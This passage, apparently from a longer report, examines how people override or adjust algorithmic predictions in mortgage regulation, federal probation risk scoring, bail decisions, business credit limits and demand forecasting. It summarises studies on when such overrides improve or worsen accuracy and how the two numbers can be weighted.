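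The CFPB followed on 22 April 2026 with a rule, effective 21 July, stating that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the agency adopted the rule as proposed despite receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In August, Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reported that the CFPB's new examination procedures also omit a paragraph that listed disparate impact as a way to prove discrimination.

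Examiners can still compare overrides after this change, because the comparisons are meant to find similar people whom a lender treated differently. They are now less likely to challenge an override policy that a lender applies evenly. Suppose a bank approves low scores only for applicants with at least $50,000 on deposit. If far fewer Black than white applicants have that much, the policy could once have raised a question of disparate impact, even if the bank followed it consistently. Examiners can still use the gap between 5% and 12% in the example to choose which files to open, but they would now need to find unequal treatment in those files. Courts can still hear disparate-impact claims about mortgages, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

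### The model risk guidance before and after April 2026

Fair lending examiners ask whether lenders treat people equally when they make overrides. Under the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which had the same text as the OCC's, a model was probably weak if its override rate was high or if overriding it consistently improved the results.

The San Francisco paper instead attributes frequent overrides to a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's credit policy. This explanation may fit mortgages better, because a lender with stricter limits than Fannie Mae will often deny loans that Desktop Underwriter approves, and the lender cannot redevelop Fannie Mae's system. A high override rate is a reason for a bank to investigate, but the bank needs the reasons for the overrides and the later loan outcomes to determine whether the model, the policy or the underwriters are at fault.

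The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, drops the passage on overrides but still recommends comparing model outputs with real outcomes. Where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, it suggests using those comparisons to assess the judgment as well. This suggestion applies to choices made in building the model and does not cover an underwriter's decision to reject its output in a single case. A bank can still track overrides, but its model reviewers no longer have a specific passage in the guidance to cite when they ask for the data.

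SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with complex or widespread models may also need it.

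Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy would probably fall outside it. Regulation B still requires the lender to name the bankruptcy as the reason for the refusal.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that only calculates a probability of default. Banks should rely on their own risk management to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools. If a bank used a generative model to review mortgage files that Desktop Underwriter had approved and to recommend denials, SR 26-2 would not cover that model, but the bank would still have to give each rejected applicant the actual reasons for the denial.

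## Overrides of risk scores in probation and bail

Overrides in probation and bail are easier to test than those in the American mortgage register, because police records show later arrests. In most studies of these overrides, the original scores predicted re-arrest better than the risk levels people replaced them with. However, an officer or judge can change how likely someone is to offend, for example by supervising them more closely, which makes the results harder to interpret.

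### How the federal score works

Federal probation officers in the United States supervise people who are serving a sentence of probation or have left federal prison. They use a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to estimate how likely each person is to reoffend. The officer scores 15 factors, which cover criminal history, education and employment, drug and alcohol use, social networks and attitudes. The total determines the risk level:

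| Score | Risk level |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Low |
| 6 to 9 | Low/moderate |
| 10 to 12 | Moderate |
| 13 to 18 | High |

The level guides how closely the officer supervises the person. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes how officers may choose a different level if they think the score understates or overstates the risk. A supervising officer must approve the change. An approved change works as a hard constraint, because the new level determines the supervision regardless of the score.

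Officers can make a policy override for people who have committed sex offences, are persistently violent, have a severe mental illness, or are young with a long criminal history. An override for any other reason is discretionary, and the officer must justify it in writing. For example, an officer might raise someone with a score of 4 from low to moderate risk after learning that the person has just threatened a former partner.

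An officer can apply a policy override without having formed any opinion about the individual. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) reports that the courts' policy recommended that officers start people convicted of sex offences at the high level. The officers then assessed how dangerous each person was and were supposed to lower the level for those who did not belong there. A man with a score of 4 could therefore be at the high level before anyone had assessed how dangerous he was.

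### What happened to 259,571 people

The 2020 study by Cohen and colleagues covers 259,571 people whose first PCRA assessment was between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%. Sex-offence overrides affected 4.8% of the people studied, discretionary overrides 5.1% and other policy overrides 0.7%.

About 99% of the overrides raised the level. Roughly three-quarters of the discretionary ones moved the person by a single level, whereas 93% of the sex-offence overrides put the person at the high level. The next table shows how many of the 27,480 people had a new arrest within two years:

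| Level | People by score | People after override | Re-arrest rate by score | Re-arrest rate after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,766 | 175 | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 9,452 | 5,503 | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 5,229 | 4,801 | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 33 | 17,001 | 18.2% | 16.9% |

The original levels separated these people well, apart from the high level, which had only 33 people. After the overrides, the moderate and high levels had the same re-arrest rate. The 17,001 people whom officers had moved to "high" also had a lower re-arrest rate than the study average of 18.9%.

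Cohen and colleagues also used the accuracy measure from the bank rating example. Here it is the chance that someone with a new arrest had a higher risk level than someone without one, so 50% is no better than random.

| Type of override | People | Accuracy of original levels | Accuracy after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 66% | 51% |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 63% | 60% |
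| Discretionary | 13,228 | 67% | 63% |
| All | 27,480 | 67% | 56% |

These figures cover only people whose risk level was overridden. Nine in ten people kept their original level, so the loss of accuracy across the whole system must have been much smaller.

The drop to 51% for sex offences is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule that puts 93% of a group at one level cannot rank the people within that group, even if all of them belong there. The re-arrest rate is more informative. It was 13.8% for the people whom officers moved to the high level under the sex-offence policy, well below the average for everyone under supervision. The smaller drop for discretionary overrides is in some ways stronger evidence against overrides, because officers making those decisions were trying to tell individuals apart.

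To allow for other differences, Cohen and colleagues matched people with overrides to people without them who had similar scores, ages and backgrounds. At the same supervision level, the odds of re-arrest were 57% lower for people with overrides. This is largely the same as the earlier finding, because a person moved to the high level by an officer might have scored 4, while anyone there without an override had scored at least 13.

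The officers' written reasons suggest why their discretionary overrides did not help. The most common reason, given in about a quarter of cases, was substance abuse, and more than half of all the reasons concerned something the PCRA already measures. If a drug problem has already raised a person's score, raising the risk level because of it counts the problem twice. The re-arrest figures offer little support for the view that the tool gave drug problems too little weight, though the officers may have thought so.

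Cohen and colleagues advise officers to use overrides sparingly, but they see a risk in banning them. Officers who could not change the risk level might instead change the answers that produce the score. Auditors would find this much harder to detect than an override, because the file would show a high score and no override.

### Earlier and Canadian studies

Cohen and colleagues (2016) found much the same pattern in 58,524 federal assessments. Officers overrode 9.4% of the risk levels, and 98% of those overrides raised the level. The assessments date from 2012 and 2013, which the 2020 study also covers, so the two studies are not independent.

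Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied Canadian data from a different scoring tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, officers overrode the risk level for 35.1% of 1,905 people convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of 24,245 people convicted of other crimes. They raised 14.9% of all levels and lowered 1.6%. The changed levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the original ones.

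Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) reached a similar result in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, which covered 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode 15.4% of the risk levels, and 94.1% of these overrides were upward. The changed levels were generally less accurate. Orton and colleagues also give an example of a sensible downward override, for a person who has a high score but is physically incapacitated.

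Excessive caution by officers doesn't seem to be the only reason overrides fail. In a smaller Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), which Cohen and colleagues review, officers lowered the risk level for 144 people and raised it for 93, yet accuracy for those people still fell.

### Could closer supervision explain the results?

Suppose that 100 people have risk scores that imply 19 re-arrests. An officer correctly expects 28 and raises their supervision level. The closer supervision prevents nine re-arrests, so the data show 19, as the scores implied, and the officer appears to have been wrong.

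The 2020 study responds to this objection by noting that the overall re-arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the changed levels. But the two rates would match however well supervision worked, because both count the same people and the same arrests. They therefore do not show how many arrests there would have been without the overrides.

The 2016 study allows a better test because Cohen and colleagues also counted how often officers had contact with each person or with people who knew them, such as employers and relatives.

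| Original level | Supervision level | Contacts per month | Re-arrest rate within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.1 | 4.0% |
| Low | High | 3.1 | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | Low/moderate | 1.7 | 10.9% |
| Low/moderate | High | 3.3 | 10.8% |
| Moderate | Moderate | 2.5 | 21.0% |
| Moderate | High | 3.7 | 21.0% |
| High | High | 3.3 | 32.0% |

If the low scorers whom officers moved to the high supervision level had been high-risk, they should have been re-arrested about as often as people who scored high. Both groups had about three contacts a month, but the re-arrest rate was 4.2% for the low scorers and 32.0% for the high scorers. Closer supervision cannot explain that gap unless it worked far better for people with low scores.

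A more modest defence of the officers is that they may have picked people slightly riskier than their scores implied, and supervision may have removed the extra risk. People with overrides also received more treatment. Among low scorers, the probation office paid for treatment for 55% of those with overrides and 10% of the others. But the extra risk and the benefit of supervision would have had to cancel out almost exactly at all three levels, which seems unlikely. The test also provides little evidence about discretionary overrides, because the sex-offence policy accounts for nearly nine in ten of the low scorers moved to high.

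*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) gives some idea of how much supervision might matter. It examined 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were next to a cut-off between supervision levels. When officers raised the level, the re-arrest rate over three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than when they followed the algorithm. When officers lowered the level, there was no clear change. On this evidence, upward overrides prevented crime, and downward overrides saved staff time without reducing safety.

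The officers chose whom to override, however, so the groups may have differed from the start. People whose level they raised were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, but more for violence. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick riskier people, in which case the true benefit would be even larger. That is plausible, but the mix of differences does not establish it. They also say officers were assigned to parolees at random, but their main calculation compares people with and without overrides. A stronger test would compare everyone assigned to officers who often raise levels with everyone assigned to officers who rarely do.

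Even if the whole effect is real, it is too small to justify the federal overrides. A reduction of 8 percentage points from Georgia's rate of 62% means that supervision prevented about an eighth of re-arrests. If it prevented the same share among the 17,001 people whom federal officers moved to the high level, their re-arrest rate without the overrides would have been about 19%, roughly the average for everyone under federal supervision, instead of 16.9%.

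### Bail judges who depart from an algorithm

The missing information is a more serious problem in bail decisions, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date and has little chance to commit a new crime outside. Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall. The study defined misconduct as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended.

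The method depends on defendants being assigned to judges more or less at random, according to the shift on which their case comes up. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, but some release far more of them than others. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate in that judge's cases would be the rate for all defendants. When no judge does, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants released and extend the trend to 100%. For example, if misconduct were 10% for judges who release 80% of defendants and 11% for those who release 90%, a straight line would reach 12% at full release. In the actual data, the estimate for all defendants was 14.7%.

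They then repeat the calculation using only defendants with scores below a given cut-off, to estimate what would happen if the algorithm released exactly those people. At a cut-off that releases just over 80% of defendants, the estimated misconduct rate is 13.8%. Finally, they compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge could otherwise appear skilled by releasing few people.

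By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain. Angelova and colleagues reported the same main findings in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

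The misconduct rate among people the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still increase the number of incidents, from about 13 to nearly 15 per 100 defendants, because the judges released only 83% of defendants.

The findings rely heavily on extending the trend. Without it, the detained people might all have committed misconduct or all behaved well, so the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But many judges released nearly all of the low-scoring defendants, so the trend does not have to extend far. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

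### The skilled minority

Luck alone does not seem to explain why 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance variation.

The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. A cap on the override rate, like those that European banks set for their rating models, would therefore restrict both groups. The groups also had similar experience. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group.

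The skilled judges differed from the less skilled ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct well. After a hearing in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less skilled judges' release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed.

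A hard constraint gives all of these judges the same authority, and a soft input based on their average reliability would discount the best judges along with the rest. Weighting each judge separately would be better in principle, but even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered most individual estimates too imprecise to identify the skilled judges. The federal probation studies group overrides by type, not by officer, so they cannot show whether a similar minority of officers improved on the PCRA. That would not be surprising, since loan officers and demand forecasters have improved on models in some settings.

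### Overrides with another aim

Some federal officers raised a person's level because the person wore an electronic monitor or owed fines. These conditions create work for the officer but do not mean that the person is more dangerous, so a low re-arrest rate afterwards would not show that the officer made a mistake.

This defence is weaker for bail judges. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct. To allow for the possibility that judges cared more about serious crimes than missed court dates, the researchers also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. On that measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

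But judges do respond to other pressures. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. An auditor can therefore learn more from the fall in overrides about the election's effect than about the judges' opinion of the algorithm.

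Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation is easier to defend if the defendant later offends. A judge who does not override the algorithm may therefore still disagree with it, like a pathologist who accepts an AI's score because the rules require it.

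### Should a raised level count as a prediction?

A risk level that an officer raised because of a policy should not be recorded as a prediction. In the 2016 federal data, 32% of people who scored high were re-arrested within a year, compared with 9% of those raised to high under the sex-offence policy. Anyone who read "high" as a forecast for the second group would overestimate their risk more than threefold. A developer who trained a new model on the changed levels would build the same error into it.

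The policy may still be reasonable, because a small chance of a grave crime can justify closer supervision, just as an expensive missed default can justify a lower cut-off at a bank. General re-arrest rates do not refute this. The 2016 study also counted arrests for violent offences, including rape and sexual assault, and found a rate of 0.6% for low scorers whether or not officers had moved them to high risk. That is some evidence against the policy, but the rate for those moved represents only about eight people over a single year.

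The policy was originally justified partly on the grounds that a general tool might not work for people convicted of sex offences. Later research found that the PCRA does predict their reoffending, and that many of them have lower re-arrest rates than other people under supervision. According to Cohen and colleagues, the federal courts have since changed the policy, and officers must now complete a background investigation before they assign a supervision level. The override rates from 2012 to 2017 may therefore not describe current practice.

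Probation offices could avoid the confusion by recording the predicted risk and the supervision level separately. The invented records below are for the man convicted of a sex offence and the person who threatened a former partner:

| Field | Sex-offence policy | Recent threat |
|---|---|---|
| PCRA score and level | 4, low | 4, low |
| Officer's own prediction | None yet | Moderate |
| Supervision level | High | Moderate |
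| Reason | Policy, assessment pending | Threatened former partner on 2 March |

Only the officer's "moderate" is a human prediction that researchers could compare with the tool's. The "high" is a decision about supervision and belongs in statistics about workload and policy. If an officer raised a level because of an electronic monitor, the prediction would stay low and the monitor would be recorded as the reason for the higher level.

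Closer supervision could still hide whether the officer's "moderate" was right. To find out, a probation office could approve discretionary increases for a random half of the cases that officers consider least urgent. Re-arrests among the people whose level was not raised would show whether the officers had predicted better than the score, and comparing the two halves would show the effect of the extra supervision.

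## Adjustments by lenders and demand forecasters

Lenders and demand planners can adjust a model's prediction slightly, whereas a bail judge can only follow or reject a recommendation. They also learn the outcome within weeks, from a paid invoice or a sales figure. Their adjustments have improved on the model more often than overrides did in probation and bail. But adjustments have also made predictions much worse, particularly when the people making them gained from a higher number.

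### A slider for credit limits

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. Credit2B converts the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit, which averaged about $92,000.

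On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for each customer. It started at the recommended limit, and a credit manager could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". Credit2B told these suppliers to use the slider when they had information about a customer that the model lacked. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

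The control group was also free to depart from the model. Before the experiment, loans in both groups differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average. But many suppliers needed a Credit2B report to approve a loan, and moving the slider changed the report, which made departures easier to justify. The experiment therefore compares people who had more discretion with people who had less, rather than comparing people with a machine.

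After the slider appeared, the average gap between loans and recommended limits grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group. Total lending did not measurably change, because managers paid for a few large increases with many small cuts. Costello and colleagues then compared how the two groups' loan portfolios performed in January and February 2019. The intervals below follow from the paper's standard errors:

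| Outcome | Change in slider group relative to control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of current balances that became up to 30 days late | −13 percentage points | −21 to −5 |
| Probability that a loan went to a collection agency | −0.6 percentage points | −1.0 to −0.2 |
| Average Experian credit score (0 to 100) | +2.8 points | +0.9 to +4.6 |
| Sales orders | +97% | +4% to +274% |

Costello and colleagues describe the effect on orders as 68%, but they measured orders in logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.68 means that orders nearly doubled relative to the control group. The interval is so wide that the true effect could be very small or very large. The effect on collections is as large as the slider group's entire collection rate before the experiment, so its exact size is also hard to believe. Late payment is the more useful measure, though a bill a few days overdue is much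 less serious than the default in the loan file.

The slider helped most with private companies that had no social media accounts, where late payments fell by 18 percentage points relative to the control group. Costello and colleagues found no clear effect for private companies with accounts or for listed companies. They conclude that the model already captures much of what there is to know about visible companies, so a manager's knowledge helps only with obscure ones.

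Late payments rose in the slider group among customers with many competing suppliers. The paper suggests that managers knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. This finding is weak because it is only marginally significant and the subgroup results are inconsistent with the overall result. Late payments fell by 13 points overall, but by only 5 points among customers with few suppliers, and they rose among the rest.

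Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether private knowledge explains the results, because managers departed from the model most for newer customers, about whom they should have known least. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past payments to learn from. Sutherland also considers whether the slider worked through salience, by drawing managers' attention to credit limits. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the slider group also got the emails and banner.

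The results also call for caution because the follow-up lasted only two months and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), still reports lower credit risk and more orders in the slider group.

Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts suppliers lent. An auditor who opened a loan file might find a Credit2B report with a limit of $120,000 and no sign that the model had recommended $90,000.

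### Loan officers who change the inputs

A bank that forbids overrides can still end up with approvals that its staff engineered. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied nearly 250,000 retail loan applications. The ratings used only "hard" information, such as income, and loan officers earned more if they made more loans. The officers had no discretion over the ratings, but they entered the data on which the ratings were based.

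An officer whose applicant failed could change an entry and run the model again. In an earlier version of the paper, Berg, Puri and Rocholl found that officers increasingly used repeated trials to move applications over the cut-off. When the bank changed the cut-off, the repeated trials shifted to the new one. Loans that had taken more trials were also more likely to default, so the changes were not simply corrections.

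Suppose the pass mark is 60:

| Run | Monthly income entered | Other debts entered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,400 | €8,000 | 56 |
| 2 | €2,400 | €5,000 | 59 |
| 3 | €2,600 | €5,000 | 61 |

If the bank saves only the last run, its records show an ordinary approval with a score of 61. The recorded override rate is zero, and the model's outputs all match the final decisions. When the borrower defaults, analysts will blame the model for a score that it calculated correctly from false data.

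Some input changes are honest, as when a reviewer corrects an outdated salary in a loan file. To tell honest changes from evasive ones, an auditor needs a record of every run, not only the last, and the document that supports each change. The number of runs is also worth keeping because it predicts default. Cohen and colleagues feared that probation officers would turn to the same evasion if they lost the power to override.

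### Demand planners

Companies forecast sales of each product to decide how much to make or stock. Software usually extrapolates past sales, and planners adjust the result for things that past sales don't reflect, such as a coming promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward ones were much less likely to help than downward ones.

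*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind that study, reports that three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer, adjusted 8% of its weekly forecasts in one product group and 14% in another. In the table below, a "small" adjustment is below the median size for its group, and the direction is right if actual sales and the planner's number fell on the same side of the software's forecast.

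| Adjustments | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

An adjustment can go in the right direction and still make a forecast less accurate. If the software predicts 100 units, the planner raises this to 150 and sales are 110, the planner was right to raise the forecast but increased the error from 10 units to 40. About a third of upward adjustments went too far in this way, at both the manufacturers and the retailer. A few were so large that the manufacturers' mean error for upward adjustments rose from 29% to 40%, even though the median error fell.

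The retailer's planners apparently confused expected sales with the amount they wanted in stock, which should be higher if running out is costly. They often entered the desired stock in the field for expected sales, recording a decision as a prediction, as a probation officer does when "high" really means "wears an electronic monitor". Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, tested a similar effect on 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. A high service-level target, meaning a high required chance of not running out, made people more prone to forecast too much during promotions. In an earlier experiment they cite, such targets raised forecasts even when people were told to give only the most likely demand.

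At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave smaller median errors than the software did. Planners can look skilled when they correct a weak model, but a company would often gain more by replacing the model.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), the largest recent analysis, is less favourable to planners. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Again, downward adjustments tended to help, especially large ones, while upward ones were more likely to hurt. Results varied widely between companies. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, the improvement rate for accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets.

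### What helpful adjustments had in common

The obvious reason to let people adjust a model's predictions is that they may know something useful that the model doesn't, and there is some evidence that this matters in lending. In the slider experiment, suppliers had written a comment about the customer in 18% of the cases where they departed most from the model, and in 6% of the others. One comment read "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more soft information, which does not fit easily into a model's fields.

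Compared with lenders, demand planners seem to have less information that their software lacks, or to use it badly. The 2025 analysis by Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners used such information effectively. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues instead. Fildes and Goodwin mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment. That is a poor reason to adjust if the error was a one-off.

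The size of an adjustment is a less reliable guide to whether it improves the forecast than the four-company study suggests. Fildes and colleagues reasoned that planners make large changes only when they have strong information. But Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?*, found that smaller adjustments produced better forecasts, although very large ones sometimes helped. Both can be true if planners make large changes for different reasons. For example, one planner might double a forecast because a customer has signed an order, while another might do so because the sales team is hopeful.

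The direction of an override may matter mainly because of incentives. A planner who cuts a forecast usually disappoints colleagues in sales, so probably needs a good reason. Loan officers whose pay depends on volume face similar upward pressure. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examined a company that switched loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger and the default rate was 28% higher.

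*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, where private information ought to help most. The gap was wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues also found that loan officers added less where such conflicts existed.

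*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

To know which of its adjustments rest on private information, a company has to record the reasons for them. Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues visited had software with a field for notes, but planners used it so haphazardly that they could not explain their own past adjustments from the notes.

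### Averaging the model and the manager

If people both know things and overreact to them, a company can give their number only part of the weight:

reported value = model's forecast + weight × (manager's forecast − model's forecast)

A weight of 1 on the manager's forecast makes it a hard constraint, and a weight of 0 ignores it. Blattberg and Hoch proposed a weight of one half in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). They combined a model's forecasts with a manager's in five business forecasting situations, and the combination was more accurate than either alone in all five. It raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by an average of 0.09 over the better of the two.

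The invented forecasts below show how an average can beat both of its parts:

| Month | Actual sales | Model (error) | Manager (error) | Average (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 90 (10) | 120 (20) | 105 (5) |
| February | 140 | 100 (40) | 160 (20) | 130 (10) |
| March | 100 | 110 (10) | 130 (30) | 120 (20) |
| April | 120 | 100 (20) | 130 (10) | 115 (5) |
| Mean error | | 20 | 20 | 10 |

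In January, February and April, sales fell between the two forecasts, so averaging them partly cancelled the errors. In March, both forecasts were too high, and the average beat only the worse one. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, found that the best weights are closer to equal when outcomes fall between the two forecasts more often. Experts deserved the most weight when they had more experience and departed only modestly from the model.

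Blattberg and Hoch's rule calls for a manager who forecasts independently. The planners in the four companies saw the software's number first, so averaging simply halved their adjustments. Fildes and colleagues tested this on data that they had set aside, along with two other rules. One ignored the smaller half of all adjustments, much as the tolerance band for liver biopsies ignores one-point differences. The other estimated from each company's past forecasts how much weight upward and downward adjustments deserved, which is close to a soft input for numbers. These are the median errors:

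| Adjustments | Software alone | Planner's number | Halved | Small ones ignored | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Retailer, upward | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% | 35.6% | 21.1% |
| Retailer, downward | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 21.3% | 11.8% |

Halving the adjustments worked well for the manufacturers, although one company accounted for the gain on downward adjustments. At the retailer, halving weakened good downward adjustments and kept half of each bad upward one. Estimated weights did far better there because the planners' errors were large and consistent. Ignoring small adjustments was the least useful rule, and Fildes and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to improve accuracy. Many small changes were cautious steps in the right direction.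 This is evidence against using a tolerance band to improve forecast accuracy, though the band for biopsies is also meant to keep scores consistent.

Estimated weights, like soft inputs, depend on separate records of both numbers.

### Yes-or-no findings

A warehouse can stock 110 units, the average of 100 and 120, but a bank cannot report a midpoint between "default" and "no default". The bank could count "default" as 100% and "no default" as 0%, then average the label with the model's probability. In the loan file, the model's 10% and the reviewer's "default" would average 55%, above the cut-off of 50%. If the model gave 90% and the reviewer wrote "no default", the average would be 45%, below the cut-off.

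The reviewer's label decides the outcome in both cases, and it would do so for any model output between 0% and 100%. With a cut-off of 50%, equal weighting is therefore in effect a hard constraint. If the label's weight were 25%, it would decide only the files that the model puts between about 33% and 67%. A soft input would reflect how often the reviewer is wrong, but both of these weights are fixed, so a careless reviewer counts as much as a careful one.

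Some forecasts depend on whether a single event happens. Suppose a product sells 100 units in a normal month, and a customer might place one order for 1,000 more. The model predicts 100, and the manager, who expects the order, predicts 1,100. Averaging the two gives 600, which will be wrong by 500 units whether or not the customer orders. It could still be a sensible estimate of average sales over many such months, but the company would do better to record the chance of the order separately.

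### The incentive to exaggerate

A planner who knows that the company will halve every adjustment can offset this by doubling the adjustment. If the model predicts 100 and the planner believes 120, an honest entry of 120 produces a reported value of 110, while an entry of 140 produces 120. If the company kept only a quarter of each adjustment, the planner would have to enter 180.

Exaggeration also corrupts the data that the company would use to set the weight. Suppose sales are 120, as the planner privately expected. The log records a forecast of 140 and an error of 20, so the planner appears to overreact by a factor of two. An analyst who sees this pattern every month will keep the weight at one half or lower it. The planner will respond with bigger adjustments, while a colleague who keeps entering honest numbers will lose influence.

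Fildes and colleagues warned that forecasters might distort their entries to pre-empt a correction, or put less effort into them, but did not measure either effect. The loan officers who re-ran applications show that staff do manipulate entries when they care about the result. A tolerance band creates a similar temptation. If the band allows a one-point difference, a pathologist who believes that an inflammation score should be 2 when the AI gives 1 can trigger a review only by claiming to see a 3.

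A reviewer who can write only "default" or "no default" has less room to exaggerate than one who states a probability. In the loan file, a reviewer who wrote "95% sure" instead of "80% sure" would raise the combined probability from 31% to 68%, enough to change the label.

Companies can discourage exaggeration by judging planners on the number they entered, not on the blended one. The planner who writes 140 is then blamed for an error of 20. This works only if the planner cares more about that assessment than about the stock in the warehouse. A planner who wants 20 spare units for safety should be able to request them in a separate field, so that the forecast can stay at 120.

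## Statistical methods that combine a human label with a model's probabilities

In 2021, Kerrigan and colleagues published a method that weights a person's label according to their past errors, rather than using a fixed average. Its two-class version raised the probability for the loan file from 10% to 31%.

### From a label to a probability

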